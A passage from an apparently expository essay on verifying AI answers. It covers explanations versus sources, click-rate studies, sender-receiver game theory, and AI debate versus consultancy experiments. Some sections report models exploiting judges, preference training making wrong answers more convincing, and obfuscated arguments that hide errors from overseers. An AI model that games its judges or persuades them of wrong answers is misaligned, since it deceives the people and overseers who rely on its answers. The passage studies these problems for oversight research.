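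With the payoffs of the running example, the cutoff is 0.8 when the judge chooses what to check and 0.83 when the model does. The check is worth 0.10 per question when the judge chooses and 0.17 when the model does, compared with 0.50 for a judge who could see both qualities.

Any rule based on one check will reject some good answers or accept some bad ones. For example, to accept an answer whose data and method both have a quality of 0.6, the judge must be willing to accept after some claim by the model and a score of 0.6 on the aspect checked. But the model could make the same claim and pass the same check with a bad answer whose other aspect has a quality of only 0.1.

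This suggests asking the model for the part of its explanation that best supports its answer, checking that part, and holding it to a higher standard than a part chosen at random. This works only if the judge can assess the quality of the part the model picks, which a layperson often can't do when that part is a statistical method.

### Verifiable explanations and faithful ones

A *faithful* explanation accurately describes how a model reached its answer. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer. In their view, the explanation's value depends on whether it lets that person verify the answer.

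Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a path to the exit and highlights it. A person can trace the path in seconds, whereas finding one might take minutes, and can check it without knowing how the AI found it. By contrast, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might report exactly how much weight it gave to age and prior convictions. That report could be perfectly faithful and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the prediction is right.

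Fok and Weld compare the maze with a class of computing problems known as NP-complete, for which solutions seem hard to find but are easy to check. A highlighted path can prove that the maze has a solution but not that it has none, so an AI that correctly answers "no" may have nothing equally simple to show.

To support their argument, they list 29 decision tasks from published experiments and ask whether people working with an AI that explained its answers did better than either the people or the AI alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score.

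Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and some of those decisions are debatable. They classed written explanations of logical reasoning questions as not allowing it, yet in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school entrance questions, similar explanations raised students' accuracy well above the model's own. Beating both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could greatly improve a weak judge's decisions and still count as a failure if the AI alone would have done better.

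Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about individual answers and accept that faithful explanations may help developers debug a model. Faithfulness could also matter to a judge estimating α, the probability that the model is honest, because a true account of how the model works would reveal what it is trying to do. But the judge would need a way to confirm that the account was faithful, which is harder than tracing a path through a maze.

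### Explanations compared with sources

If verification matters most, a link to a reliable source should help readers more than a paragraph of argument. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people in the United States. Participants answered difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance using commercial chatbots, and exactly half were right. The responses came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

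| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy if Theta had been right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(The last two columns follow from the acceptance rates, and the final one assumes that those rates would stay the same with a more accurate model.)

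Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as expected of something people can check. But sources alone give the best accuracy only when the model is often wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, anything that increases agreement will raise accuracy, even if it doesn't help people tell which answers are right.

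None of these conditions would help the judge in the running example, who needs to be more than 1.71 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The best ratio here is 1.08. The ratios are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

Participants clicked on at least one source in only about 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect what kind of people clicked. Even so, 37% is low, given that Kim and colleagues found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people evidently can open a source without checking the answer against it.

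Readers also missed errors that they could have caught from the explanation alone. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time after a contradictory explanation and 83% after a consistent one. The contradictions weren't part of the experimental design, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

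People seem much more likely to look at evidence when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. Two evidence documents were a click away on the same screen. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

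Participants used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones. That ratio of about 2.1 would earn about 0.09 per question in the running example. The experiment can't show how much of this difference came from the evidence, because every participant had access to the evidence and the AI also displayed a certainty score. With only eight claims, the correct verdicts may also have been easier or harder to judge than the incorrect ones.

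In Warren and colleagues' experiment, written explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, but they did reduce checking: 83% of participants opened all the evidence when they had no explanation, compared with 55–57% when they had one. People can therefore treat an explanation as a substitute for the evidence it is supposed to help them assess.

### How often people open the sources

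Outside experiments, people rarely check the sources an AI cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary with cited sources. They clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages, and on an ordinary search result in 8%, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

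Chatbot users don't click many links either. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Many of those sessions probably involved tasks such as rewriting an email, with nothing to look up. But people click infrequently even when asked to check answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate for any chatbot was about 12%, and the students were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

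People may have good reason not to click. Most searches have low stakes, and by the calculation above, checking may not be worth the time if the summary is usually right. But when so few readers click, citations give a model little incentive to be accurate. If readers open a source after 1% of answers, they can catch at most 1% of unsupported citations. To deter unsupported citations, a penalty that depended on readers noticing would have to be more than 100 times the reward for acceptance. One reader's complaint can protect many others if the developer acts on it, but every reader has a reason to leave the checking to somebody else.

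A judge also can't infer much from a citation that nobody has checked. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on questions about the news and found only a weak relationship between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of responses, the second-highest rate, but ranked fifth for accuracy, at 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. Six models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

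Even an interface that does much of the checking may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that breaks an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each with evidence from the papers, and flags unsupported claims and omissions. In the study, 26 researchers edited AI-written text using either this tool or ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less when they used the tool, but they didn't edit its text more heavily. They were short of time, which a judge needs to act on a warning, and some found the interface cluttered.

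### Whether better models are easier to check

In the calculation of the value of checking, d stayed fixed while the model improved. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether d changes too, by measuring how well a model's justifications help raters tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Simple accuracy would be a poor measure, because a rater who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater who sees only the answer judges it correctly. Their measure is the average across the groups:

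v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4.

Each v is the share of correct verdicts in one group from raters who have seen the justification. The groups are based on the rater's verdict from the answer alone. FP is wrong answers the rater accepted, TN is wrong answers rejected, FN is right answers rejected, and TP is right answers accepted. A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as one who guesses at random, and a perfect rater scores 1.

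They applied the measure to seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions, using 200 questions from each. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly on wrong answers. They also followed two small open models through training. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but v_bal changed little. For one of the models, Tulu 3.1, the score on the hardest group of wrong answers in grade-school mathematics (those that had fooled the rater without a justification) fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after training on human-style preferences.

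Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the justifications for wrong answers more convincing. This fits the argument that training for approval closes the gap between how well a model can defend right and wrong answers. But the difference between models could also arise because a stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on harder questions, where a weak rater would struggle regardless of the justification. Sorting answers into groups only partly corrects for this.

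Either explanation has the same practical consequence for the judge. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while the share of its wrong answers that the judge can catch falls from 70% to 50%, the value of checking drops from 0.28 to 0.10. If that share had stayed at 70%, the value would have dropped only to 0.14.

These results rely on three small language models as raters, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The raters could reason briefly when they saw only the answer but had to decide at once when they saw the justification, so v_bal doesn't isolate the effect of the justification. Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it matched human judgments best in a study of 19 undergraduates. The agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

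The justifications did not measurably help the students. They judged competition mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference well within chance. Language models that had to answer without reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when given the justifications. The students could already work through many of the problems, whereas the justifications supplied reasoning that these models couldn't do for themselves. The study was small and covered only 40 mathematics answers, so it doesn't show how people would fare with problems beyond their ability.

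Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. Making the text more structured, more professional or simpler had mixed effects, and on grade-school mathematics every style lowered the score for every model. They also added expressions of doubt to the answers a model was least confident about. The gains were usually below 0.02, and hedging every answer or none tended to work as well as choosing which ones to hedge. The models' confidence didn't identify their errors well enough for the wording to help.

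New information did help. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each answer with other attempts at the same question and mention any disagreements in the justification. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083, but the method didn't work reliably for factual questions. For those, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086.

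Both methods depend on where the added information comes from. Comparing a model's attempts exposes accidental slips, but not a mistake the model makes every time or a wrong answer it has learned to defend consistently. In the factual test, the rater still couldn't check the claims and relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts. Those verdicts were useful because Sonnet had more knowledge than the rater and no incentive to get the answer accepted.

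## Adding a second model that argues against the first

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the answers it checked, but a judge can also use a second model that gains when the judge rejects the first model's answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such a scheme in 2018 and called it *debate*. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides which is right. They reasoned that refuting a lie should be easier than telling a convincing one. How far that holds depends on what the two models can prove and what the judge already knows.

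### What one side hides, the other can show

In the example with five reliability scores, from 0 to 4, an unsuspecting judge who assumed that silent models had the average score of 2 would overrate those that scored 0 or 1.

Suppose an opponent also sees the score and can prove it, but wants trust to be low. The first model proves the score if it is 3 or 4, and the opponent proves it if it is 0 or 1. Both stay silent only when the score is 2, which is what the unsuspecting judge takes silence to mean. A different assumption would work just as well. If the judge took silence to mean a 3, the first model would prove a 4 and the opponent would prove any score below 3.

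*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) asks when competition of this kind brings out all the relevant information. A judge who knows the issue and the parties' preferences well, and who reasons strategically, may not need competition, because unraveling works with a single sender. If the judge lacks both that knowledge and the ability to reason strategically, competition is generally not enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition, full disclosure requires that, whatever the truth is, some sender wants the judge to know it.

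Two models that both gain from the judge's trust don't meet this condition, because neither benefits if the judge learns about a low score. A second opinion from a model with the same incentives therefore doesn't protect an unsuspecting judge.

An opponent also helps when evidence is sometimes missing. Suppose each model can prove the score only half the time. With only the first model, the unsuspecting judge assumes a score of 2 when the model is silent, but the average score in those cases is about 1.6. With an opponent, the average score when both are silent is 2, because low scores go unproven as often as high ones. If the opponent could prove the score only a quarter of the time, that average would be about 1.8, so the judge would still be slightly too generous.

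In the running example, the first model can prove some of its correct answers and the opponent can refute some of the wrong ones. The judge must still decide whether to accept answers that are neither proved nor refuted. Only the proofs change decisions if the judge rejects these answers, and only the refutations do if the judge accepts them. The judge's payoff is therefore the higher of the payoffs from using proofs alone and refutations alone, not their sum.

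| Share of answers that are correct | Judge's payoff with no evidence | With proofs of half the correct answers | With refutations of half the wrong answers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

As the first model improves, refutations become more useful to the judge than proofs. When most unproven answers are right, the judge has trouble interpreting a missing proof, but can still tell from a refutation that an answer is wrong.

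### Two models that can only talk

If neither model can prove anything, adding an opponent doesn't by itself help a judge who has no other information. Suppose the first model gets 1 when the judge accepts the answer, the opponent gets 1 when the judge rejects it, and both can determine whether it is right. However the judge reads the debate, each pair of messages leads to acceptance with some probability. The models are then playing a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and the game is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Such a game has a single value, which here is the probability of acceptance when both play as well as they can. The judge therefore accepts right and wrong answers equally often and does no better than by ignoring both models, as with a single model rewarded only for acceptance.

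A second model is more likely to help when each model's preferred estimate moves with the truth, as in Crawford and Sobel's game. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analysed a judge who consults two such experts in turn. The judge always gains by consulting both if their biases point in opposite directions, but never if they point in the same direction. No equilibrium reveals everything when each expert speaks once, but allowing a rebuttal can produce full revelation if the experts have opposite biases.

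The judge could also ask both models at once, believe them if their reports match, and respond to a mismatch with an estimate that both would dislike. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that equilibria based on this strategy are implausible when the judge wants to know a single quantity. If either model has even a tiny chance of error, some mismatches will be honest mistakes, and the judge no longer has good reason to respond so harshly.

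His main result concerns questions with more than one dimension. Suppose a judge needs to know how fast and how secure a program is, and one model is biased toward overstating its speed while the other is biased toward overstating its security. The judge can learn both by asking each model about the quality it has no incentive to exaggerate, however large the biases are. More generally, the judge uses each model's report to adjust the estimate only in directions where that model has no incentive to mislead.

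This requires both models to know the truth and the judge to know the direction of each bias. Battaglini's basic theorem also assumes that the quantities can be arbitrarily large or small. Most importantly, the two biases must not lie along the same line, meaning that they must concern different things. Two models arguing for opposite answers to one question don't meet that condition, even though opposite biases help the judge in Krishna and Morgan's analysis.

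### An opponent that tells the judge where to look

Debate can do much more when the judge can check part of an argument. In the last section's example of a ten-step derivation with at most one faulty step, checking five steps at random was worth 0.10 to the judge. If the opponent knows where the fault is and names that step, the judge can catch every wrong answer by checking only that step, which raises the value to 0.70.

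The judge doesn't have to trust the opponent for this to work. The opponent always gains from a rejection, so it will object to a step even when the whole derivation is sound. That objection is cheap talk, but it gives the judge a specific step to check, and if the derivation is sound, the judge will find no error there.

### An expert and an uninformed rival

Even if the judge can't check the arguments, a little background knowledge makes a difference. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who must choose between two speakers. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows the number, and the other, whom they call the quack, knows nothing about it. Each names a number and cares only about being chosen. The judge wants to choose the expert but can't tell the speakers apart. However, the judge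 has a private estimate of the number, which is off by at most e in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely.

A claim is plausible if it lies within e of the judge's estimate. In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack draws a number at random from the distribution of true answers. When only one claim is plausible, the judge chooses the speaker who made it and learns the true number. When both are plausible, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert, so the judge does equally well choosing either one.

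The way the judge breaks these ties determines what the quack does. Take e = 0.5. A quack who says 0 is plausible half the time, but one who says 1 is plausible only a quarter of the time. If the judge settled ties by flipping a coin, saying 0 would win 25% of the time and saying 1 only 12.5%. The quack would always say 0. (This couldn't last, because the judge would learn that whoever says 0 is the quack.)

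The judge therefore breaks ties in favour of the more extreme claim, meaning the one less likely to seem plausible beforehand. In equilibrium, when a quack's claim seems plausible, it wins 42% of the time if the claim is 0 and 83% if it is 1. Each claim wins about 21% of the time overall, so the quack has no reason to prefer the safe one. The expert has no reason to exaggerate either, since the truth is always plausible and a false claim might not be.

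With e = 0.5, the judge picks the expert 79% of the time and learns the true number for certain 58% of the time. With e = 0.1, the figures are 95% and 90%, and with e = 1 they are 67% and 33%. A judge with the payoffs of the running example does better by accepting a claim only when the other one is implausible than by always accepting the claim it picks. At e = 0.5, the first rule gains 0.58 per question and the second loses about 0.04.

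Hörner and Onuchic prove that making the debate more elaborate would not help this judge pick the expert more often. The judge also doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because favouring the extreme claim in a tie doesn't leave the judge worse off. But this equilibrium is only the best of many, and babbling is still one of them.

### Rewarding a choice and rewarding a belief

Earlier work on reputation was less encouraging. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analysed a speaker who is rewarded for appearing well informed to the listener. This speaker slants reports towards what the listener already expects, and in general no truthful equilibrium exists.

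The same problem would return in Hörner and Onuchic's game if each speaker were rewarded according to how strongly the judge believed that speaker was the expert. Two plausible claims would have to earn equal rewards, which would make the safe guess attractive, just as a coin flip does. A judge who chooses between the speakers can favour the less expected claim while still believing that both are equally likely to be right. This choice matters more than having a second speaker. Hörner and Onuchic also find truthful equilibria with one speaker and a fixed alternative, although in some cases the quack then makes extreme claims too often.

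They apply this to the common practice of training chatbots by having people choose the better of two responses. In their model, such comparisons can keep a system truthful when it has the information it needs, and all the fabricated answers come from a system that lacks it. This is encouraging, but it depends on how people choose when both responses look plausible. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that, in human preference data, responses that match users' existing beliefs are more likely to be preferred, which is the opposite of the tie-breaking rule that keeps the quack from pandering.

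Real training also differs from the model because developers often compare two responses from the same system, so both speakers may be experts, or neither. The judge's prior opinion of the systems also matters. If the judge thinks one speaker is 60% likely to be the expert and e is 0.5, that speaker, when uninformed, makes only claims between −0.67 and 0.67. A system with a better reputation would thus make less extreme errors.

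The truthful equilibrium still exists when the expert's knowledge is imperfect, but the rival's information has to be a degraded version of the expert's. The proof doesn't cover two models that each have information the other lacks, which is probably the usual case when they come from different companies.

### Debate and consultancy with human judges

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, right or wrong. The model has the same goal whether the answer is right or wrong, so consultancy closely matches a sender whose only goal is to get its answer accepted. If the judge can't check the arguments and wrong answers are as easy to defend as right ones, consultancy should persuade judges without making them more accurate.

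In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. Half of the people held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers.

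| Experiment | Format | Judgments | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

Consultants had a large effect on what judges believed, even though the overall changes under consultancy were small. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the share of judges who agreed with the consultant rose from 61.9% to 83.9% when it argued for the right answer, and from 39.1% to 62.6% when it argued for the wrong one. The consultant was about equally persuasive either way, as the theory predicts for a sender whose goal doesn't depend on the truth.

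Carro and colleagues' results have the same pattern. Of the 41 people who were right before consultancy, 18 switched to the wrong answer, and 16 of the 39 who were wrong switched to the right one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After a debate, only 4 of the 38 people who had been right switched, compared with 19 of the 54 who had been wrong.

These gains would not be enough for every judge. Judges in the running example would earn about 0.13 per question if they accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in Rahman and colleagues' debates. They would lose 0.16 at the rates after consultancy and 0.11 at the rates after Carro and colleagues' debates.

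### What these comparisons leave uncertain

Carro and colleagues' experiment split 507 participants across five conditions, and only 172 were in the comparison between debate and consultancy. Those two groups started at different levels of accuracy and finished about 9 points apart, with a standard error of nearly 8, so final accuracy alone doesn't establish that debate was better. The within-person improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correcting for multiple comparisons).

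Two other groups in the experiment also read a debate on the question they were judging before discussing it with other people or with language models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all 324 people in the three groups, it rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the main comparison.

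Rahman and colleagues collected many more judgments, but from only 68 people, so the judgments are not independent. Debate had a 15.2-point advantage over consultancy among people with mainstream views, partly because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Assigning the sides also makes the consultant wrong about half the time, far more often than a good model would be. If a consultant were right 90% of the time and persuaded people at the rates in Rahman and colleagues' study, its judges would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. Judges who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. Debate's advantage in these experiments is that it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, which matters less for raw accuracy when wrong answers are rare.

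Assigned sides also don't show how well a model would defend a wrong answer of its own. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, whose earlier training had encouraged truthfulness, would drift towards a shared position, so they told each one to keep to a consistent line. A model that believed a falsehood, or had learned to benefit from it, might argue for it more convincingly than one assigned to defend it. Carro and colleagues' formats also differed in that consultancy judges could question the model, whereas debate judges only read a finished transcript.

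### Quotations that the judge could trust

Early experiments on debate used long passages that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, short debates failed to help people answer questions about such passages. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates did better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker models and people find the right answer, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

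In these experiments, debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations from the hidden passage. A debater could choose a misleading quotation but couldn't invent one, and its opponent could respond by quoting what the first debater had left out. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts's setting. The gains therefore came from a mixture of verifiable evidence and cheap talk, so they don't show that opposing arguments would help without the quotations.

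In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks with language models as judges. When the debaters had no hidden passage to quote, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This fits the theory, but quotations from a hidden passage also gave judges information they otherwise lacked, so the comparison can't separate the value of verification from that of the extra information.

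People became more accurate in Carro and colleagues' debates, even though the debaters had no hidden passage and no system of verified quotations. Perhaps people knew enough to notice which story better fitted other things they had heard, much as Hörner and Onuchic's judge uses a rough private estimate. Wrong answers may also have been harder to defend, since some required Claude Opus 4.5 to deny well-documented events.

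### Language models as judges

The same debates gave mixed results when language models judged them. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant, and consultancy lowered its accuracy by a similar amount. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than a coin flip.

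Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn and could be talked out of a correct answer by the false side. Gemma-3-4B may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results suggested that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. People don't fit this account neatly, because they benefited from debate even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably large.

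Rahman and colleagues had better results with language models as judges. Models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona. How well a model judges evidently depends on the questions and the prompt as well as its general ability.

Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues trained their debaters against the judges. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper, a single trained model learned to exploit a fixed judge, but training models to debate reduced this kind of exploitation. Wells and colleagues reported in 2026 that training debaters with a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but that the debaters still learned some ways to exploit the judge. Adding an opponent may therefore slow, but not prevent, the decline in what a judge can learn from explanations.

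### When the opponent has no useful reply

An opponent can refute only the errors it can detect, and two copies of one model are likely to share many errors. Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time, half of its errors are shared, and the opponent can refute 80% of the other errors but none of the shared ones. The refutations are then worth 0.16 per question to the judge, compared with 0.32 if no errors were shared. Opposing rewards don't solve this problem, because they give the opponent an incentive to expose errors but not the ability to detect the shared ones.

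A falsehood can also be as persuasive as the truth. Carro and colleagues instructed a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold different beliefs about a topic, then had them read a debate and discuss it. An outnumbered copy that started with the true belief gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for one that started with the false belief. On panels of different models the pattern reversed, to 18.7% and 25.8%, though with three judges this could be due to chance.

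The hardest case is an argument too long or technical for anyone to check completely. An opponent might have good reason to think that a thousand-step argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. It can then tell the judge only that there is a mistake somewhere, and it would say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call arguments with such hidden mistakes *obfuscated arguments*, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a modified form of debate in 2025 to reduce the problem. Even when the opponent can identify the faulty step, the accusation doesn't help a judge who lacks the expertise to check it.
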